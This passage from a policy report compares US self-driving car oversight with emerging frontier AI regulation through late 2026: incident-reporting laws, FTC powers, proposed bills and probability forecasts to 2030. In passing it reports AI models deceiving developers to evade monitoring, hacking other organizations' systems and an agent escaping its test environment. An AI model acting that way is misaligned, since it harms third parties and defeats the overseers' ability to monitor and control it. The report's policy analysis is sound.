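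The accord leaves open the possibility of turning its steps into law "over time", but the White House was not in a hurry to do so. The vice president praised the policy of working with AI companies instead of regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*). Trump planned a board of about ten people to oversee AI safety (The Straits Times, 2026, *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion*).

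On December 3 the administration's AI task force and the companies agreed on deadlines for four of the accord's goals, according to Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026), which quotes Semafor's reporting. The companies have until the end of the month to hire the external auditors. The accord is still nonbinding, but the deadlines make it easier to see when a company fails to meet a goal. The Federal Trade Commission could bring a deception case against a company that falsely claimed in public to have independent audits.

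### Incident reporting in California and New York

Two state laws come closest to NHTSA's standing order. California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect on January 1, 2026. Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act in December 2025, after agreeing on amendments that brought it closer to California's law, and it is due to take effect on January 1, 2027.

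| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|
| Takes effect | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 |
| Who must report | Developers of models trained with more than 10^26 calculations | Large frontier developers, with annual revenue above $500 million |
| To whom | The Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services |
| Deadline | 15 days after discovery, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 72 hours after determining that an incident occurred |
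| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation, only for developers with revenue above $500 million | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |
| Who sues | The state attorney general | The state attorney general |

California defines a critical safety incident in four ways:

- someone steals, changes or gains unauthorized access to model weights, and this results in death or bodily injury;
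- a catastrophic risk materializes and causes harm;
- the developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or bodily injury; or
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke that behavior, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk.

A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The definition covers specific dangers, such as a model helping someone make biological weapons or carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight.

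These thresholds are far higher than those in the standing order, which requires a robotaxi company to report even a scratch if its car hits another vehicle. In 2026 AI companies disclosed several incidents in which their models had hacked other organizations' systems. Under SB 53, a developer would not automatically have to report such a break-in as a loss of control if nobody was hurt. The developer might have to report it if the model had deceived the company to escape monitoring and the company concluded that the episode materially increased the risk of a catastrophe. California therefore receives reports on few of the near misses that could warn of a worse incident, the same gap that NHTSA left in its crash reports.

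The public also learns less about AI incidents than about car crashes, for which NHTSA publishes data monthly. California exempts AI incident reports from its public records law and will publish anonymized summaries once a year, starting in 2027. Secrecy is easier to defend for these reports than for crash reports, since a detailed AI incident report could show others how to misuse a model. But outside researchers will not be able to compare AI companies as they have compared Waymo and Cruise.

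SB 53 adds some duties that have no counterpart in the standing order. Large developers must publish a framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. The framework can be undemanding, but California can penalize a developer that breaks it, whereas a self-driving company could abandon its federal self-assessment without penalty. Large developers must also send California summaries of the risks from using their models internally, and the law protects employees who report dangers.

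California's Office of Emergency Services can also accept compliance with a federal reporting rule in place of the state's if the federal rule is at least as strict, but no such federal rule currently exists.

### Federal powers that could compel reports

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has the power most like NHTSA's. Under section 6(b) of the FTC Act, it can order companies to file "annual or special" reports about their business, conduct, practices and management, even if it doesn't suspect a violation.

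The FTC has already used section 6(b) on AI companies. In January 2024 it ordered Alphabet, Amazon, Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI to explain their investments and partnerships. In September 2025 it ordered seven companies to explain how they test for and monitor harm to children and teenagers from chatbots that act as companions. The 2025 orders show that the commission can ask about safety as well as competition. Nothing in the wording of section 6(b) would prevent the commission from asking every frontier developer for an annual report on serious incidents.

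Such an order from the FTC would be weaker than NHTSA's in two ways. First, a company that ignored it would owe a few hundred dollars a day, far less than NHTSA can seek, and only after a 30-day notice. The government could also ask a court to compel an answer. Second, the FTC has no power to recall a dangerous model. To act against the company, it would have to show that the company had behaved unfairly or deceptively.

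The Paperwork Reduction Act, which may have disrupted NHTSA's order in 2026, would at first be a smaller problem for AI oversight. The Act applies when an agency asks ten or more people or companies the same questions, and there are few frontier developers. But the White House budget office presumes that a demand covering all or most of an industry meets the threshold, even if the industry has fewer than ten members. The FTC could question a few companies without the office's clearance, but a permanent reporting system would probably need it.

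The president could also revive the Defense Production Act demand, and the export statute lets Commerce obtain records from anyone subject to it. Both would give information to national security officials, who might have good reasons to keep it secret. The FTC is better suited to public reporting, because its job is to protect consumers and it already publishes studies based on such orders. The obstacle is political, since the administration prefers agreements with these companies and Congress has not given the FTC a statutory duty to watch for catastrophic AI risks.

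### Amodei's proposal

In November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed legislation for frontier developers in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. The legislation would require risk assessments and outside testing, place evaluators inside the companies, and let the government block risky training. A company would also have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause in AI development.

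The proposal would replace several voluntary arrangements with duties. CAISI could test a model whether or not its developer had signed an agreement, and the government would no longer have to treat a safety problem as an export problem. Anthropic had asked for something similar during the June standoff. It wanted the government to be able to block unsafe deployments under a statutory process that was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts", according to EIN Presswire's *Did the US Order Anthropic to Suspend Claude Fable 5* (2026).

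David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the November plan "regulatory capture", Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (2026). The charge is that large companies want rules that smaller competitors can't afford to follow. It has some merit, since embedded evaluators and repeated outside tests would cost a startup proportionally more. But a law could exempt smaller companies, as SB 53 exempts them from its penalties, and the waiting period would mainly affect the companies with the strongest models, including Anthropic.

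A more practical objection is that someone would have to decide when a model is "much stronger" and when training is too risky. NHTSA has failed for years to agree on a test of whether software drives well, and AI models perform a much wider range of tasks. The plan also conflicts with Trump's promise, made on the day of the September accord, that the government would not limit AI development.

### The counterparts side by side

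The table matches each self-driving instrument with the AI arrangement that does the most similar job.

| Self-driving instrument | Legal basis | Nearest AI counterpart | Legal basis | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guidance and self-assessments | Safety Act allows it but does not make it binding | 2023 commitments and September 2026 accord | None | Voluntary, with first deadlines for the accord |
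| AV STEP, the voluntary review program that NHTSA withdrew | Safety Act | CAISI agreements and the 30-day access framework | Executive orders and agreements, with no statutory duty on developers | In use, framework unpublished as of September |
| Interpretation letters | Safety Act and regulations | Commerce opinions on remote access | Export control regulations | Posted, but at odds with the June letter |
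| Standing order on crashes | Safety Act, section 30166 | 2023 federal reporting demand | Defense Production Act | Revoked in January 2025 |
| State crash reporting | State law | SB 53 and RAISE Act incident reports | State law | California in force, New York from January 2027 |
| Part 555 exemption with conditions | Safety Act, section 30113 | June 26 letter clearing Mythos 5 for named partners | Export Control Reform Act, disputed | Superseded on June 30 |
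| Recall | Safety Act, section 30118 | June 12 letter that led Anthropic to switch off two models | Export Control Reform Act, disputed | Withdrawn |
| Federal safety standards | Safety Act, section 30111 | None. The classified cyber test decides which models are covered, not which are safe | None | No standard |
| State driving permits | State law | None. Neither SB 53 nor RAISE requires permission to release a model | None | No permit |

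### What a Safety Act for AI would supply

The Safety Act lets one agency collect crash reports, investigate defects and order recalls. For AI, some of those functions are divided among bodies with different purposes, and no body is responsible for the rest.

Suppose an AI agent escapes from a test environment and damages another company's computers, but nobody is hurt. California might not require a report. The FTC could demand one if its commissioners chose to. CAISI could test the model if the developer agreed. If the tests found a serious fault, the FTC could try to prove an unfair practice, and Commerce could restrict foreign access if it were willing to defend the June theory in court. No federal agency could declare the model defective and order the developer to fix it, as NHTSA can with a car whose software drives it into a closed lane.

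## Forecasting AI oversight from the self-driving record

Whether a federal agency gets clear power over dangerous AI models depends mainly on Congress. If the Congress that ends on January 3, 2027 passes no comprehensive self-driving statute, it will be the fifth in a row to fail since 2017. Based on that record alone, the next Congress would have about a 14 percent chance of passing one. The differences between AI and cars make a statute more likely for AI, but make some other kinds of oversight less likely.

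### A base rate from five failures

The 14 percent comes from Laplace's rule of succession, which estimates the chance that the next attempt will succeed when past results are almost the only evidence:

(successes + 1) / (trials + 2)

With no successes in five trials, the rule gives a 1/7 chance, or about 14 percent, that the next trial will succeed. The rule assumes that before the first trial every success rate from 0 to 100 percent is equally likely, so the estimate starts at 50 percent. It falls to 33 percent after one failure and 25 percent after two.

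The same method gives a 75 percent chance (6/7 × 7/8) that the two Congresses sitting between January 2027 and January 2031 both fail to pass a self-driving statute, and a 25 percent chance that at least one succeeds. The second fraction is larger because a sixth failure would make success look less likely.

With only five trials, the result depends heavily on the starting assumption. Many statisticians prefer the Jeffreys prior, which gives more weight to success rates near 0 and 100 percent and produces an estimate of 8 percent instead of 14. The definition of success matters too. If Congress had enacted the driverless truck provisions and they counted as a success, the estimate for the next Congress would be 2/7, or 29 percent.

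Many of the same members argued about preemption and lawsuits in each of the five Congresses, so the later failures added less evidence than independent attempts would have. If negotiators settle those disputes, the old failures will be a poor guide to the next vote.

AI has a shorter record, since frontier AI has been a serious subject in only two Congresses, those of 2023–24 and 2025–26. Two failures imply a 25 percent chance of success in the next Congress and a 40 percent chance of at least one success in the next two. These figures are higher than those for self-driving cars only because there have been fewer failures to count, so they don't show that AI bills have better prospects. Judging those prospects requires looking at how AI differs from cars and at who will be voting.

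### How long each instrument lasted

The table gives lifespans to December 2026. Instruments still in force could last much longer.

| Instrument | Period | Lifespan | What ended or changed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 policy with safety letters | September 2016 to September 2017 | 1 year | A new administration replaced it |
| 2017 self-assessment guidance | Since September 2017 | 9 years | NHTSA supplemented it in 2020 and is preparing a replacement |
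| California's driverless permit rules | Since April 2018 | 8 years, 8 months | The state expanded them in April 2026 |
| Nuro's exemption | February 2020 to February 2022 | 2 years | It reached the statutory time limit |
| Standing order on crashes | Since June 2021 | 5 years, 5 months | NHTSA narrowed it in 2025, and its paperwork approval probably lapsed in 2026 |
| AV STEP | Proposed in January 2025 | Never took effect | NHTSA withdrew it in June 2026 |
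| Federal AI reporting demand | October 2023 to January 2025 | Under 15 months | A new president revoked the order behind it |
| Federal AI testing agreements | Since August 2024 | 2 years, 4 months | The parties renegotiated them |
| California's AI incident reports | Since January 2026 | 11 months | No change so far |
| Export license for Anthropic's models | June 12 to June 30, 2026 | 18 days | The Commerce Department withdrew it |

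Reporting requirements with clear statutory authority may outlast voluntary programs. The best evidence is what happened to the two federal reporting requirements after the change of president in January 2025. The standing order, which rests on an explicit power, survived, but the AI requirement, which relied on a defense production law, did not.

NHTSA also used the reports itself. In May 2026 it opened an investigation of the robotaxi developer Avride after reviewing crash footage and reports that Avride had filed under the order, according to Covington. Officials are less likely to abolish a reporting requirement when their own investigators rely on the reports.

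But the hypothesis is wrong as stated, because the longest-lived federal instrument in the table is the voluntary guidance of 2017. It works better if limited to instruments that place substantial demands on companies. The 2016 policy and AV STEP both called for detailed safety information from companies without a clear power to compel it, and neither survived the next administration. The 2017 guidance placed so few demands on companies that nobody had much reason to remove it.

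The AI testing agreements are an exception even to the narrower version. They have lasted more than two years, even though they are demanding and no statute requires companies to take part. Companies may value the government's expertise on weapons and cyberattacks, or they may fear what officials would do if they refused.

Ten cases are too few to prove a general rule, but they suggest that a reporting duty in an AI statute would probably outlast the president who signed it. They also suggest that the voluntary accord of September 2026 will last longest if its audits stay undemanding, though undemanding audits would defeat much of its purpose.

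### Where the analogy with cars breaks down

Missy Cummings, an engineer and former safety adviser at NHTSA, drew lessons for AI from self-driving cars in *What Self-Driving Cars Tell Us About AI Risks* (2023). Most were technical, such as that AI fails in ways that are hard to predict and that maintaining a system matters as much as building it. These lessons apply to AI models more easily than lessons from the politics of self-driving cars do. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* instead bases its lessons for Congress on state and international AI rules. Those rules are a better guide to what a law should contain, but most are too new to show how long such measures last.

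The biggest legal difference is that AI has no equivalent of the Safety Act. Agencies therefore have less to offer as a substitute for legislation, which makes a statute more likely. The same gap makes compulsory reporting without a statute less likely, and makes courts more likely to strike down any measure an agency improvises.

AI harms are also harder to detect and attribute than car crashes. A crash leaves damaged vehicles at a known place and time, often with a police report. The victim of a cyberattack may never learn that the attacker used an AI model, or whether the model made much difference. This difficulty makes both a statute and a state order against a particular model less likely.

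However, developers' own disclosures have partly made up for that. When sponsors introduced a federal bill in July 2026, Representative Erin Houchin, an Indiana Republican, cited an advanced AI system that had escaped its developer's test environment that week, according to the Office of Representative Obernolte. The episode became an argument for legislation without anyone having to find a victim.

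A state can order robotaxis off its roads, but a developer can offer a model to users in every state from servers anywhere. States are therefore much less likely to halt a model than they were to halt cars. The model's nationwide reach also strengthens the industry's case for preemption, because a developer that could not separate one state's users from the rest might have to shut the model down nationwide. Anthropic faced that problem with foreign users in June.

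AI is changing faster than driving software, so an agency is less likely to finish a technical standard before the technology changes. Faster change also means more can go wrong before 2030. Both effects favor a statute that sets reporting and audit duties now and leaves the technical details to an agency.

National security gives Congress and the White House a stronger motive to act than traffic safety did. It should make federal control more likely, especially over models that can carry out cyberattacks, and make federal law more likely to override state law. It also makes judges more cautious about blocking a measure and officials more likely to keep incident reports secret.

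### Small drones as a second case

Small drones are a more encouraging precedent, because exemptions led to a general rule within a few years. In 2012 Congress told the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which had barred almost all commercial drone flights, to write a rule for small drones. The same law let the agency authorize low-risk flights in the meantime. The FAA granted the first exemptions, to film companies, in September 2014 and had granted more than 5,000 by the time its general rule took effect in August 2016.

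NHTSA had no comparable instruction for driverless cars. The FAA also had a strong practical reason to finish, since every commercial operator needed its permission and thousands were asking for it. NHTSA didn't face that pressure, because few driverless car companies need an exemption.

The drone rule was also easier to write because the FAA could limit the danger without testing how well any software made decisions. The rule covered aircraft under 55 pounds and generally required pilots to fly in daylight, keep the drone in sight and stay below 400 feet. An AI regulator could copy some of this by restricting how people use a model, but the restrictions would be much harder to enforce on a model that anyone can reach through the internet.

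The drone record also supports the narrower hypothesis about clear authority. In December 2015 the FAA began requiring hobbyists to register their drones, an information duty that conflicted with the 2012 law barring the agency from making new rules for model aircraft. A federal appeals court struck down the requirement for those aircraft about 17 months later, in May 2017. Congress restored it by law that December.

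The main lesson for AI is that rules can take years to come into force, even when Congress orders them. The drone rule took about four and a half years from statute to effect. If an AI law passed in 2028 and left every duty to later rules, few of those duties might be in force by the end of 2030. Reporting would start much sooner if the statute itself imposed the duty to report.

### The bills and votes awaiting the next Congress

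The most developed federal proposal is the FRONTIER Act, a narrower successor to June's draft of the Great American AI Act. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists three Republican and three Democratic sponsors and shows that the House referred the bill to committee on July 23. It would do by statute several things that the government has tried to do by request or improvised order. The Office of Representative Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) sets out its main terms:

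- Frontier developers would have to report critical safety incidents to a new Commerce Department official, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation per day.
- Large developers would publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and undergo an independent audit every year.
- The very largest would also retain a federally licensed verification organization, which would have to refer an imminent catastrophic risk to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours.
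- The Secretary could suspend or restrict a model for 45 days on a preliminary finding, or for 90 days on a full written one, and the developer could challenge the order in court.

The federal government could restrict a frontier model because of imminent catastrophic risk only by using the emergency power, so it could no longer use export controls for that purpose, as it did in June. In return, states could not impose new transparency, audit or incident-reporting duties on developers concerning catastrophic risk. The summary names the laws of California, New York and Illinois as targets.

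This is a better trade for states than the self-driving bills of 2017 and 2026 offered, because outsiders would check the largest developers' work, and state attorneys general could receive reports and help enforce the law. But the summary describes no clause that would end the preemption if a court struck down the federal duties, so state rules could remain blocked with no federal duties in their place.

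Senators have been discussing a different bill. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a draft that would override state AI laws, let the government block certain unsafe models, and require developers to design their products to prevent catastrophic risks. The negotiators disagreed over who should run the safety tests. *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reports that talks between Ted Cruz, the Republican chair of the Commerce Committee, and Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat, had stalled by late September. Cruz said any committee vote would have to wait until after the election.

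The House was not much further along. Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that eleven AI bills had cleared committee over the summer, but none had reached the floor by September 17. The self-driving bills show that a bill can clear committee and go no further.

The November election then gave Democrats both chambers. Chris Van Hollen, who is challenging Chuck Schumer for Senate majority leader, has promised mandatory independent evaluation of leading AI companies (Giella, 2026, *Chris Van Hollen unveils AI plan*). In a letter to both candidates, the Office of Senator Hickenlooper (2026) said the party could hold up to 56 seats and called for a plan on the new leader's first day. It also suggested considering a ban on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems make themselves more capable without human control.

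Even with 56 seats, Democrats would need four Republican votes to pass most bills, and then President Trump's signature. Trump said in September that the government would not limit AI development, and neither party alone has enough votes to override a veto. But some companies now want more than voluntary promises. OpenAI has backed mandatory outside reviews, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*. That support could make it easier for Republicans to vote for a law, especially one that overrides state rules.

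### Published forecasts

Forecasters have done well by expecting little from Congress in the short term. With 19 days left in 2025, the consensus forecast in the RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Forecasted Questions* was a 1 percent chance of a federal AI law that year, down from about 4 percent in May. No such law passed.

Longer forecasts are harder to use. In August 2025, Metaculus (2025) showed a 35 percent chance that the United States would mandate safety checks for AI models before January 20, 2029. Regulations and executive orders would also have counted, so the implied chance of a statute was lower. The forecast also came before the public escapes by AI agents, the companies' calls for legislation and the Democrats' victory.

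Manifold's market *When will a national law be in force in the US* gave a 71 percent chance of a national AI safety law before 2031. But the site uses play money, and traders bet little of it on this market. The odds of a law before 2030 were lower than the odds of one before 2029, which is inconsistent because any law that met the earlier deadline would also meet the later one. The market also gave a 34 percent chance of a law before 2026.

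Another small market, Manifold's *Federal AI preemption passes by January 3, 2027?*, showed a 24 percent chance of preemption, but the date of that figure is unknown. A 3 percent chance is more realistic, since four weeks are left and the Senate talks were stalled when last reported. Preemption would most plausibly pass as part of the annual defense bill.

### Predictions to 2030

The probabilities below are this report's own judgments, drawn from the base rates and the differences between AI and cars. They are rough, so a few percentage points should not matter.

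| Prediction | By December 31, 2028 | By December 31, 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| Congress enacts binding safety duties for frontier developers | 40% | 60% |
| A federal duty to report serious AI incidents is in force | 30% | 55% |
| A federal statute displaces at least part of a state frontier AI law | 25% | 40% |
| A state forces a developer to withdraw a frontier model there on safety grounds | 7% | 15% |
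| A federal court blocks a federal agency measure aimed at frontier developers or state AI laws | 25% | 40% |
| Congress enacts a comprehensive law on driverless cars | 20% | 35% |
| NHTSA's standing order, or a rule replacing it, is in force on that date | 85% | 80% |

A safety statute counts if it requires testing, audits, risk plans or incident reports, but not if it only funds research or only overrides state laws. The reporting duty must cover at least three developers and carry a penalty, and a one-time questionnaire would not qualify. A court order counts even if a higher court later reverses it. A driverless truck law does not count as a law on cars.

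The estimates for a federal AI statute start from the base rates of 25 and 40 percent and rise because Democrats will run both chambers, several large companies support legislation, and no agency has powers over AI like NHTSA's over cars. The 2028 estimate stays below 50 percent because a bill needs votes from Republican senators and this president's signature. A new president takes office in January 2029, which gives supporters another chance.

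Mandatory reporting will probably come only through that statute. Almost any bill likely to pass would include it, and the Federal Trade Commission is unlikely to order reports on its own under the current administration. The estimates for mandatory reporting are lower than those for a statute because Congress could pass a law late in the period, or the agency could miss its deadlines.

Supporters of a federal statute would probably have to accept some preemption to get it passed. The estimates assume that about two-thirds of the laws Congress might pass would displace some state rules on frontier AI. Congress is unlikely to pass a law that only blocks state rules after the Senate's 99 to 1 vote in 2025.

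No state issues permits for frontier models, so a state that wanted to halt one would probably have to persuade a judge to order its withdrawal under a general law, such as one on consumer protection. The developer could argue that one state was regulating the whole country. A forecast that simply copied the self-driving record would leave out these obstacles and put the chance of a state halting an AI model far above 15 percent, because California has forced two robotaxi companies to stop some or all of their driverless service since 2023.

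A federal agency is more likely to lose in court over AI than NHTSA has been over its orders on driverless cars, none of which a court is known to have struck down. The Federal Communications Commission is the most likely to lose, if it tries to override state AI laws, because its authority to do so is doubtful. Agencies can reduce the risk of defeat by withdrawing a weak measure before a judge rules, as the Commerce Department did in June.

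The driverless car estimates are somewhat above the base rates of 14 and 25 percent, because the lopsided committee vote on driverless trucks suggests a deal is possible. NHTSA is likely to renew or replace the standing order before it expires in April 2028, because the order is easy to obey and useful to investigators.

### Events that would change the odds

A major accident would change the statute forecast most, if the public could see AI's part in it. If investigators conclude by the end of 2029 that a frontier model materially contributed to at least 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage, the chance of a statute by the end of 2030 should rise to about 80 percent. Without such a finding, it is about 50 percent. The 60 percent in the table assumes roughly a one-in-three chance of such a finding.

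The increase is not larger because neither the Tempe death in 2018 nor Cruise's crash in 2023 led to a federal statute on self-driving cars. An AI accident could also divide Congress if one party blamed the developer and the other blamed the person who misused the model. An accident would probably affect the states sooner, and the chance of a state halt by 2030 should double to about 30 percent.

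President Trump's position matters most before 2029. If he endorsed a specific bill, the chance of a statute by the end of 2028 should rise to about 65 percent, and if he firmly threatened a veto, it should fall to about 20 percent.

Lawsuits over state AI laws could shift the forecasts in either direction. State of AI, which publishes predictions about AI policy, is tracking whether the Justice Department's task force sues over California's frontier AI law. Companies would have more reason to accept federal duties in exchange for preemption if California won, and less if it lost, because a ruling against the law would already give them much of what they want from preemption.

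If NHTSA let the standing order expire in April 2028 without replacing it, there would be much less reason to expect statutory reporting duties to last. An AI reporting duty created by agency order would probably rest on weaker legal authority, so it would be even less likely to survive a change of president.
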